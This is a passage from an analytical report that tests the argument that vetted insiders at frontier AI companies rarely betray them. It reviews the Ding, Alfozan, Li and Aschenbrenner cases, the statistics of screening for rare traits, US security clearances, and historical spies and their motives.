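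Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) describes the stolen material as more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Somebody with these designs could build a better system for training a model but would not have a model.

Google didn't know that Ding was also pursuing a career at Chinese startups. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports the prosecutors' account that a young Chinese company, Rongshu, offered to make him its chief technology officer, and that he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, in 2023. A Zhisuan document described his experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". While he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google badge to make it seem that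 he was at his office. Accountability depends on records that tie an act to a person, and the badge records showed him in the wrong country.

According to the indictment, Google's investigators became suspicious in December 2023, after he uploaded more files from China. His first upload had been more than 18 months earlier.

The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* announced the first indictment of Ding, a former Google engineer, on four counts of trade secret theft. By the time of the trial there were 14 counts, and in January 2026 the jury found him guilty of all of them, seven for theft and seven for economic espionage, which means stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that in August a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, threw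 out the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit.

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine (Business Today, *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

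This is the most solid case on the public record, and it counts against two of the argument's premises. The first concerns vetting. Ding had passed Google's hiring process, and in 2021 he became a lawful permanent U.S. resident, which requires government background checks. He began copying files the next year. His talks with Rongshu began around June 2022, so no earlier check could have found them.

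The second is accountability. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison, but the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, so Judge Chhabria had to exceed it to sentence Ding to a year. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Defenders of the claim can fairly argue that Ding also lost his job and his reputation and now has a criminal record, which would deter most engineers. But a penalty deters only people who expect to be caught, and Ding went undetected for a year and a half at a company with far more security staff than most.

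### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the allegation that he planted a recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI staff found the device on September 30, 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The company determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it or take part in meetings there.

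OpenAI's own specialists found the device during a sweep for bugs, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). The company told Forlini that it restricted Alfozan's access, put him on leave and took back his equipment while it worked with the FBI on when to dismiss him. On October 5, however, a camera filmed him in the conference room again, looking behind the television. It is unclear which restrictions were already in force. At about the same time, he allegedly left a bag containing his wallet and a second, similar recorder in another room at OpenAI. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

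Prosecutors also describe how he prepared. According to the FBI complaint, he used an AI productivity agent for about a month, until September 16, to ask about meeting rooms and their calendars (The Straits Times, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*). Forlini adds that he allegedly used a chatbot, through his wife's account, to ask about building, installing and encrypting audio recorders.

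After the arrest, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Nothing made public since then contradicts this, but in a November 23 filing, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. They said many of these recordings included discussion of possible trade secrets. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) also reports from the filing that he kept AI-generated transcripts, apparently uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, and had a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership. An upload to Dropbox doesn't prove that anyone else heard the recordings.

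If the prosecutors are right, OpenAI found the recorder within two days, but the recording had been going on for weeks. The first public assessment of the damage was also incomplete. When Forlini reported the arrest, neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence that anything had leaked. So a company's early statement that an insider took nothing important is weak evidence, even if made in good faith.

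Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. The October 27 indictment accuses him of intercepting oral communications, not trade secret theft or espionage, as Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) points out. He faces up to five years in prison. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family tried several times to recruit him for an AI project, but they left open whether he wanted to help a government, enrich himself or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. He denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government and gave investigators access to his phone.

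The trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027. At the November hearing that set the date, Judge Chhabria, who is also presiding over this case, worried that the defense was not getting all the evidence it should, according to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. Most of what the public knows about the case therefore comes from the prosecution. In late November another judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). Prosecutors then asked the court to return him to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) gave the hearing date as December 3.

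Whatever the verdict, the allegation shows that companies can overlook insiders if they count only people with permission to read sensitive information. Alfozan would not have appeared on a list of people allowed to read OpenAI's executive plans, but the alleged recordings required only a badge that opened the building and a few minutes alone in a room. Recruiters also had little reason to worry about his record, which included a degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and five years at Meta.

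### Xuechen Li at xAI, and cases outside AI models

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, in a federal court in California. According to the complaint, Li copied confidential files about Grok, xAI's family of models, from his work laptop to a personal system in July 2025, shortly before he was to start a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that he then deleted logs and renamed files to hide the copying. The company said its security software revealed the copying, and that Li admitted taking files when it confronted him in August. He had sold about $7 million of xAI shares.

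In early September 2025 a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Courts use such orders to prevent harm while they consider a dispute, and this one did not establish that xAI's claims were true. xAI's lawsuit against Li, its former employee, was a civil case, so the court could award damages or forbid conduct but not impose a prison sentence.

By xAI's account, Li's case is closer than Ding's to what the trusted-insider argument concerns, because the files were about the models themselves. It also shows why a small staff offers limited reassurance, since Li was among xAI's first few dozen engineers and the company was small enough for colleagues to know one another well. He allegedly copied the files within weeks of his departure, when the threat of dismissal was little deterrent. Ding also moved his files to his own computer just before he left.

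Another case involving Google may have nothing to do with AI models. In February 2026 a grand jury charged three engineers from San Jose, Samaneh Ghandali, Mohammadjavad Khosravi and Soroor Ghandali, with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies and with obstructing justice. According to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, confidential data went to unauthorized places, including Iran. Samaneh Ghandali had been a US citizen since about 2018, according to the U.S. District Court, Northern District of California's *Indictment* (2026). The charges in this case are also allegations, but if they are true, she had passed the government's checks for citizenship as well as an employer's.

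In an older case, a jury in 2022 found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify critics on the platform. Prosecutors accused a second former employee, Ali Alzabarah, of similar help, but he had left the United States before they could charge him. The threat of prosecution is weaker when the accused can leave the country, which is why the judges in Alfozan's case spent so long on whether he would flee.

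### Theft, leaks and whistleblowing

Companies may describe very different acts as mishandling confidential information. Three kinds matter here:

- Theft for gain: an insider takes information for personal benefit or for a competitor or a foreign government, and usually hides it.
- A leak: an insider gives confidential information to journalists or other outsiders without permission, for any of a variety of reasons.
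- Whistleblowing: an insider discloses what they believe to be wrongdoing or danger, to somebody who could do something about it.

Whistleblowing and leaks to the press overlap, since a whistleblower may go to the press, but the law protects only some disclosures. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act, for example, protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime, but not someone who sends the same document to a reporter.

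Leaks appear to be far more common than theft. If the five people who described OpenAI's security to Reuters were all current employees, about 1 in 900 staff spoke to reporters for a single article. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources for an article about Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of these people may have left their companies or had permission to talk, but if leaks counted as betrayals, p would probably still be well above 1 in 10,000.

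OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 shows how hard it is to decide who counts as a leaker. He worked on the team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and the company accused him of leaking. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing anything he thought sensitive. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company had cited a memo he wrote to the board about weak security as a reason for firing him. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

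Both accounts could be partly true. An employer can have a real rule against sharing internal documents and still enforce it more readily against someone who has annoyed management. Aschenbrenner agreed that he had shared a document. The dispute was over whether it was confidential and why he lost his job. Nobody publicly accused him of selling anything or of working for a competitor or a government.

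On October 9, 2026, the day it fired Alfozan, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Nothing except the date links their case to Alfozan's. The company said an investigation had found that the three violated its policies on handling sensitive information. The Straits Times reports that they published a letter giving their account of the dismissals and arguing that such abrupt firings could create uncertainty among employees and weaken a culture in which researchers can raise safety concerns.

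OpenAI's statement is about whether the three researchers broke a rule, while their argument is about how firing people in this way affects everyone who stays. That argument could be right even if they did break the rule. But OpenAI can reasonably say that it cannot guard dangerous research if employees decide for themselves which rules to follow, which is the problem that Bostrom and colleagues described.

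Whether these dismissals support the trusted-insider argument depends on where the main danger lies. Strict enforcement makes internal use safer if the main danger is a malicious employee. But if it is the model, or the company's own decisions about the model, then employees who speak up are one of the safeguards, and a company that frightens them loses some of that protection. The argument that expert staff will notice a misbehaving model also depends on those staff feeling free to report it.

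### The cases side by side

| Person and employer | Kind of case | What they took or disclosed | Duration | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Theft for gain | More than 2,000 pages on AI chips and data centers | About a year of copying | Convicted; nearly a year in prison; appealing |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | Alleged theft | Files about Grok | Around his departure in July 2025 | Civil suit; temporary restrictions on his work in September 2025 |
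| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Alleged secret recording | Dozens of meetings or conversations | About a month | Pleaded not guilty; trial due January 2027 |
| Samaneh Ghandali and two others, Google and other companies | Alleged theft | Trade secrets, not known to concern AI models | Not compared here | Charged February 2026 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Disputed disclosure | A document shared with three outside researchers | One document | Dismissed 2024; no public charge |
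| Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI | Disputed disclosure | Sensitive information, according to OpenAI | Not public | Dismissed October 2026 |

### From a few cases to a rate

Ding's conviction shows that a skilled engineer whom a leading AI company hired and trusted can betray it. But the trusted-insider argument is that vetted experts rarely do this, not that they never do, and a handful of cases can't settle whether betrayal is rare.

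A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that OpenAI's staff have worked a total of 10,000 person-years, which is an illustrative guess, and that Alfozan is guilty and the only betrayer. The simplest estimate of p is then 1 in 10,000, but it is very uncertain because luck alone could have produced no betrayals or several. The usual 95% confidence interval for one observed event runs from 0.025 to 5.6 expected events, so p could be anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. For a staff of 4,500, that puts the yearly chance of at least one betrayal between 1% and 92%.

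The estimate is also biased in both directions. Choosing OpenAI because it has a known case makes p look higher than it would across all AI companies. Missed cases make p look lower. If companies catch one betrayer in four, the true p is four times the estimate, but nobody knows what fraction they catch. Ding aroused suspicion by uploading files from China, and Alfozan allegedly put a recorder where a routine sweep would find it. A more careful insider might have done neither. The public also hears only about cases that companies take to the police or to court, or that the people involved disclose. If a company quietly dismisses someone for copying files, outsiders cannot count the case.

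All the proven or alleged thefts at AI companies described here were of secrets: designs, files about models and recorded conversations. In none of them is the employee known to have used an unreleased model to cause serious harm, such as through a cyberattack or work on a weapon. A small group of Anthropic contractors came closest when they got into Mythos Preview without authorization, but no serious harm from that is known. Alfozan allegedly prepared his recordings by asking AI tools about room calendars and, through his wife's chatbot account, how to build a recorder, but neither question required an unreleased model.

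A defender can count this as modest support for step 5, the claim that misuse is unlikely. It is only modest because there have been few years in which an insider could have misused a model in this way. Even the best models could do little to help a criminal in 2022 and 2023, when Ding copied his files. Misuse is also harder for outsiders to discover than theft. Stolen designs may turn up in a competitor's pitch to investors, as Ding's did, but the only record of a harmful conversation with an internal model may be in the company's own logs.

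## What screening studies and betrayals by cleared staff show

AI companies are too young, and publish too little about their staff, to show how often vetted people betray an employer. The US government has vetted millions of people over many decades, and a few became notorious spies. Its record is the fullest public test of the premise that vetting makes insiders safe.

### How a US security clearance works

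A security clearance is a government decision that a person may see classified information, usually at the Confidential, Secret or Top Secret level. Nobody can apply alone. A government agency or a contractor with classified work has to sponsor the person. The process has four main phases, which GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit for the US Congress, sets out:

1. **Application.** The applicant fills in a long form about past jobs and addresses, relatives abroad, debts, drug use and arrests. Lying on it is a federal crime.
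2. **Investigation.** Investigators check criminal, credit and other records, and for Top Secret they also interview the applicant and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of the government's background investigations.
3. **Adjudication.** An official weighs the file against 13 guidelines, which cover matters such as money, foreign influence and criminal conduct. A bad fact does not automatically lead to refusal, but the rules resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security.
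4. **Continuous vetting.** Automated checks of public and government records look for new problems, such as an arrest. They have largely replaced the old system of investigating people again every few years.

Some agencies, including the CIA, add a polygraph, or lie detector test.

Continuous vetting improves on periodic reinvestigation. DCSA (2021) reported that it had enrolled more than 975,000 contractor employees, and that 43% of the valid alerts concerned something officials had not known. For people with Secret clearances, the alerts came about seven years before the next scheduled reinvestigation. Most of the alerts concerned crime or money, which leave records. Continuous vetting is less likely to detect a change of political conviction or a quiet meeting with a foreign recruiter, because these usually leave no record.

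About 80% of workers undergoing government vetting can start work before a final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for spring 2026. The estimate includes jobs that need no clearance, and only about half of the agencies supplied data. In 2017, a Defense Department agency sent Congress figures on 486 contractor employees whom the department had refused a clearance. Of these, 165 had already received an interim clearance, and 151 of those had concealed problems that the initial checks missed.

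### How many people hold one, and how few are refused

About 5.4 million people were eligible for access to classified information or a sensitive post on October 1, 2022, the latest date for which GAO gives a total. About 5 million of them worked for the Defense Department or its contractors. The *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, lists 4.24 million people as eligible for access to classified information in October 2019. Of these, 2.95 million had access and 1.38 million were cleared for Top Secret.

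Refusals are rare, though no official source publishes a rate for clearance applicants alone. *Security Clearance Denial Rates* (Jones, July 2026), written for a job board that serves cleared workers, uses the most recent Defense Department figures, from fiscal 2021. Adjudicators closed 836,461 cases that year and denied or revoked 1,810 (0.22%). The cases included checks for identity cards and for general suitability, so the refusal rate for new clearance applicants could be quite different.

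Earlier counts were higher, averaging about 5,657 Defense denials and revocations a year from fiscal 2016 to 2019, with 3,793 in fiscal 2020. These counts come from a lawyer's records request described in ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Denials and Revocations Down in 2020-21* (2021). The lawyer attributed the fall to the pandemic slowing the work. But DCSA's *FY20 Year in Review* (2021) reports that adjudicators cleared a large backlog and closed 1,025,005 cases, so slow work can't be the whole explanation. Dividing the 3,793 denials and revocations by that total gives a rate of about 0.37% for 2020.

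Some intelligence agencies refuse more people. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* gives denial rates from 0.0% to 5.9% at ten unnamed agencies. Part of the difference arises because some agencies drop applicants at an earlier hiring stage and never record a clearance denial. The underlying data are also poor. GAO checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found 63% inaccurate or incomplete.

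A low refusal rate could mean that vetting is so well known that people with something to hide don't apply, or that it lets nearly everyone through. Money problems figured in 378 of the 486 contractor denials, and foreign influence in 33. Vetting therefore mostly removes people whose circumstances might make them vulnerable. That is worthwhile, but few of them would ever have become spies.

### What an AI company can check

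AI companies publish little about how they vet staff, so the best comparison is between the vetting the law allows private US employers to do and the vetting the government does.

| Check | Government, for a clearance | Private employer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the applicant's past | Detailed form; lying is a federal crime | Application and interview; lying can cost the job |
| Criminal record | Government databases | Commercial search with consent; in California, only after a conditional offer |
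| Debts | Credit check | Credit check with consent; California allows it only for some jobs, including some with access to trade secrets |
| Foreign ties | Interviews and intelligence files | References and public records; the law forbids rejecting people over national origin |
| Polygraph | Required by some agencies | Barred for most employers by a 1988 federal law |
| Checks after hiring | Automated searches of government records | Monitoring of company systems, and record searches with consent |

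A company can also be stricter than the government in some respects, for example by giving candidates long technical interviews and calling former colleagues it already trusts. But it has no access to intelligence files, the most likely place to find a candidate's contact with a foreign spy service. It also cannot simply ask the government to clear its staff. Clearances require a sponsor and a need for access to classified information, and with narrow exceptions only US citizens qualify, which would exclude many AI researchers. Employees who work on a developer's classified government contracts may well have clearances, but that is not evidence that their colleagues can be trusted.

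### Why screening for rare traits fails

Even if the government's methods were available to everyone, they would still face an arithmetic problem that affects every test for a rare trait. The standard illustration comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of the use of lie detectors to screen staff.

The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, which is a base rate of 1 in 1,000. It assumed a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.90, a random spy looks more deceptive on the test than a random loyal employee nine times out of ten. The examiner must choose how suspicious a result has to be to count as a fail. The committee calculated results for a sensitive threshold, which catches most spies, and a strict one, which accuses few innocent people. The last two rows are calculated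 from the committee's counts.

| Result | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Spies as a share of those who fail | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Spies among those who pass | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

On the sensitive setting, security staff would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies. On the strict setting, eight of the ten spies would pass. Passing everyone would classify 99.9% of people correctly, compared with 99.5% for the strict test.

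The general formula is short. If b is the base rate, s the share of spies who fail and f the share of loyal people who fail, then the share of failures who are spies is

s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

On the sensitive setting, s is 0.8, b is 0.001 and f is 0.16, so about 0.5% of the people who fail would be spies. When b is tiny, loyal people outnumber spies among those who fail unless f is tiny too. If 1 in 10,000 people were spies, Anthropic's 5,300 employees would probably include one spy or none, and the same test would fail about 850 loyal people. At that rate, half of the people who failed would be spies only if the test failed about 1 loyal person in 12,500.

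Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that false alarms matter much less in hiring than among existing staff, because a company with many applicants can reject a doubtful one and take the next. It might therefore use the sensitive setting, which cuts the rate of spies to about a quarter. The 41% yearly chance of betrayal calculated earlier for a staff of 5,300 would then drop to about 12%. The strict setting would lower it only to about 35%.

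But 0.90 was a generous assumption. All 57 studies the committee used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, and it judged that accuracy in real screening was almost certainly lower. It considered job applicants the hardest to screen, because the employer has to predict future behavior from past behavior. The committee also warned that serious spies had the incentive and the resources to learn how to beat the test.

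Several different checks might do better than one. If everyone who failed the sensitive test took a second test, equally accurate and completely independent, about 256 loyal people and six spies would fail both. That is 40 false alarms per spy, instead of 200 with one test. A clearance investigation combines checks in a roughly similar way, and the committee saw good theoretical reasons for doing so but found no serious study of how well such combinations work. Real checks also overlap, so a spy with no debts and a calm manner may pass all of them.

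The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. The Energy Department later narrowed its program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people in more sensitive jobs makes sense if spies are more common there, because someone who fails the test is then more likely to be a spy.

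### Four people who passed

Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985, when he was short of money. Screening in 1962 could not have detected a plan he had not yet formed. The Soviets executed at least ten of the agents he exposed. He passed CIA polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 and paid $540,000 in cash for a house, which he explained by saying that his wife's family was rich. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

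Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, first sold secrets to Soviet military intelligence in 1979. He stopped and restarted more than once before his arrest in February 2001. The FBI never gave him a polygraph in his 25 years there. Investigators spent years suspecting an innocent CIA officer, and identified Hanssen only after the FBI bought a file on the unnamed spy from a former Russian intelligence officer.

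Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor with a Top Secret clearance, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents in 2013. According to a House intelligence committee report, he began his mass downloads in the summer of 2012. Many people regard him as a whistleblower, and in 2020 a federal appeals court found that the agency's bulk collection of phone records, which he had exposed, was illegal. Whatever his motives, his vetting was supposed to prevent this kind of leak and did not.

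Jack Teixeira worked on computer systems for the Massachusetts Air National Guard and shared classified documents with friends on Discord, a chat service, from 2022 until his arrest in April 2023. Prosecutors said that police had refused him a firearms permit because of violent remarks he made at school, and that he later cited his position of trust with the government as a reason to reconsider. Colleagues caught him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job, and an Air Force investigation found that some of them failed to report it properly.

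| Person | Employer | Approximate time before discovery | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames | CIA | Nearly 9 years | Investigators matched his bank deposits to meetings with a Soviet official |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI | 21 years, with breaks | A paid Russian source |
| Edward Snowden | National Security Agency contractor | Under a year | He went to the press and named himself |
| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard | Over a year | The documents spread online |

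No routine background check or polygraph exposed any of the four. These cases are not a fair sample, because people whom the FBI catches at the first attempt seldom become famous, so the typical betrayal probably ends sooner. But Ames and Hanssen both worked on counterintelligence against the Soviet Union, where their colleagues were as expert at finding spies as any employer could hope for, and those colleagues were still slow to suspect them.

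Vetting can fail in how it is carried out as well as in what it predicts. The Justice Department accused USIS, then the government's largest contractor for background checks, of passing on at least 665,000 investigations between 2008 and 2012 without the quality review it had promised. USIS had also carried out a 2011 check on Snowden. *Government Security Clearances Continue to Drop, Backlogs Remain*, from the watchdog group POGO, says his leaks, a 2013 mass shooting at the Washington Navy Yard and repeated bad background checks led the government to cut the number of clearances. The number fell from a peak of 5.1 million in 2013 to about 4 million in 2016. The government responded partly by trusting fewer people, which supports the part of the trusted-insider argument that relies on insiders being few.

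### Nuclear and biological work

Nuclear and biological laboratories are a closer parallel to a frontier AI developer, since one insider there could cause mass harm without passing secrets to anyone. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Bunn and Sagan advise managers not to assume that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere, that background checks will solve them, or that colleagues will read warning signs correctly. In nearly every theft of weapons-usable nuclear material whose circumstances are known, an insider stole it or helped steal it.

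One of those thieves was Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian nuclear plant. In 1992 he carried home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, taking amounts small enough to fall within the losses the plant's accounting allowed. Police found it by accident when they arrested him with neighbors who had stolen batteries. In 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, who had worked on the construction of South Africa's Koeberg nuclear power station, smuggled in four bombs for the African National Congress and damaged the plant before it opened. In 2014 someone drained the oil from a turbine at the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium, causing more than $100 million in damage. Belgian investigators suspected an insider but never publicly named a culprit. None of these acts released radiation, though Smirnov's uranium could have helped someone build a weapon.

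The most serious case in biology, the 2001 anthrax letters, is also the most disputed. In September and October of that year, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to US journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI first focused on Steven Hatfill, a scientist who later received a government settlement worth $5.8 million. It then turned to Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, who had been handling samples for the investigation. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case.

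If Ivins carried out the attacks, vetting failed badly. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his medical records and concluded that his history of mental illness would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance when he started at the laboratory in 1980, had officials known of it. In 2000 he described having paranoid thoughts in emails to a colleague. He kept his access to anthrax for years after the attacks.

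No court ever tested the evidence against Ivins, however. A scientific committee that reviewed the laboratory work at the FBI's request found in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the letters' spores coming from a flask in Ivins's care, but could not by itself prove that they did. Congressional auditors criticized the FBI's genetic testing in 2014. Other people had access to the flask, and some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have made the dried powder unnoticed. The FBI also relied on his late nights alone in the laboratory and his misleading statements to investigators, which were suggestive but circumstantial. The case is therefore weaker evidence about Ivins than about his employer, which gave him access to anthrax without learning of his medical history.

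### Are betrayals rare among millions?

The natural reply is that a handful of traitors among millions of clearance holders is a very good record. If, for illustration, ten of the 4.24 million people eligible in 2019 began a serious betrayal each year, p would be about 1 in 424,000. That is slightly below the lowest rate that Grimes estimated for leaks, and it would give a staff of 5,300 only a 1.2% yearly chance of a betrayal. This is the best statistical argument for relying on vetting, and it keeps most of its force even if the true number of betrayals is several times higher.

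But the known cases are a lower bound. If ten people a year begin betraying their employer and each goes undetected for nine years, as Ames nearly did, about 90 are active at any moment. Historians can eventually count the ones who are caught, but spies who retire undetected are missing from their counts and from the coded database of known American spies.

The betrayal rate also looks low because the denominator includes people with little or nothing valuable to reveal. Nearly 1.3 million of the people eligible in 2019 had no current access to classified information, and many others saw little that a foreign government would pay for. Recruiters concentrate on the few with valuable access. If all ten of the imagined betrayers had come from a group of 100,000 with the most valuable access, p in that group would be 1 in 10,000. The few dozen people who can copy an AI model's weights are more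 like that group than like soldiers with Secret clearances.

It is unclear how much of the low rate is due to vetting itself. The National Research Council thought that polygraph tests probably deterred some spying and prompted some confessions, whether or not they could detect lies, because people believed they worked. Nobody can count the would-be spies whom vetting deterred from applying. Fear of punishment must also explain some of the low rate, and cleared staff face much harsher punishment than ordinary employees. Ames and Hanssen received life sentences and Teixeira 15 years, while Ding, who stole Google's AI secrets, received less than one year.

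Cleared workplaces use other protections in addition to vetting. They divide secrets into compartments, so a Top Secret clearance alone opens very few of them, and a person must also show a need for the particular information. The US military requires two people to be present for work on nuclear weapons. After Snowden's leaks, the National Security Agency's director said it would extend a two-person rule to system administrators, who had been able to move large amounts of data alone. The betrayal rate among clearance holders comes from a system with all these protections, which also limit what each traitor can take. An AI company that vets its staff but lets thousands of them read the same code cannot assume it will get the same results, and its access controls need to be examined separately.

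The committee that studied the polygraph also warned that too much confidence in a screening test could lead agencies to relax other precautions, such as reinvestigating staff and watching for violations. Developers deliberately relax a precaution when they switch off a model's filters for vetted users. The record of cleared staff gives them some reason to expect honesty, but it doesn't measure how much of that honesty is due to vetting.

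## Why insiders betray

Investigators who vet people look for weaknesses they think lead to betrayal. Security officers usually group these under four motives: money, ideology, coercion and ego (MICE). Most of the evidence on these motives is about spies, and much less is about staff at AI companies.

### The four motives and their critics

One common scheme sorts the motives for spying into money, ideology, coercion and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces it in print to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States. Money covers debt and greed. Ideology means belief in a cause or loyalty to another country. Coercion means blackmail or threats, and ego includes vanity, ambition and often a wish for revenge.

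Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, argues that MICE has outlived its usefulness because it misses how motives mix and change. Its main example is Aldrich Ames of the CIA, who went to the Soviet embassy to avoid bankruptcy and meant to sell information only once, for $50,000. Instead of threatening Ames, Victor Cherkashin, the KGB officer who dealt with him, said the KGB's one concern was Ames's safety and asked how it could protect him without knowing who might inform on him. Ames wrote out a list of names. Debt explains why he went to the embassy, but not why he gave away so much more than he had planned.

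The labels also depend on who applies them. Payne (2023) adds grievance as a fifth motive and gives the example of Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States after missing a promotion he thought he deserved. Burkett lists Penkovsky among spies who acted from ideology. Both may be right, but the difference matters to an employer, because a manager knows who has missed a promotion but may never learn that someone's beliefs have changed.

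### What the counts of American spies show

The US Defense Department's personnel security research center, PERSEREC, keeps a database of Americans who spied. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses it to compare 209 people, grouped by when they began spying. The table gives each person's only or main motive, as Herbig's coders judged it from public sources.

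| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Wish to please someone | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Money was the main motive for 54% of those who began spying before 1990. *Cold War Spies* (Taylor and Snow, 2010) found a similar share, 55.4%, in a separate count. In the latest group, loyalty to another country or cause was nearly as common a motive as money. This is partly because that group includes more people who leaked to the press, broke export laws or acted as foreign agents.

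The numbers are also so small that a few cases could change the ranking of motives. The Washington Times (2008) reported that an earlier edition of the study had only 37 spies who began after 1990, 17 of them motivated by loyalty or ideology and 10 by money. Herbig warned at the time that the 11 cases since 2000 were too few to show a trend.

The data support Burkett's complaint about single labels. In the latest group, 45 of the 67 people had more than one motive, and the average was two. Wanting recognition was hardly ever the main motive, but it was among the motives of 18 people in that group, compared with two in the first. The wish to please someone fits none of the four letters well. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at the US Pacific Command with a Top Secret clearance, gave classified information to his lover, a Chinese graduate student. He changed her name to a man's on the forms where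 he had to declare foreign contacts.

Herbig's data give only indirect evidence of how often a motive arose after hiring. More than half of the latest group were 40 or older when they began, which is well into most careers. Of all 209, at least 68 (33%) reportedly had trouble with debt in the six months before they started, 19 had separated or divorced, and a conflict at work or with another person seems to have prompted 16 to act. Public accounts often omit such details, so the true numbers are probably higher. But without the same figures for loyal colleagues, many of whom also have debts and divorces, the data can't show how much these troubles raise the risk.

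Some spies have a motive to betray before they are hired. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Rita Velazquez when she was a graduate student, and she recruited another student, Ana Montes. The two trained secretly in Cuba in 1985, and Montes later became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba. A thorough check before hiring could in principle have uncovered that trip.

### Grievance before sabotage

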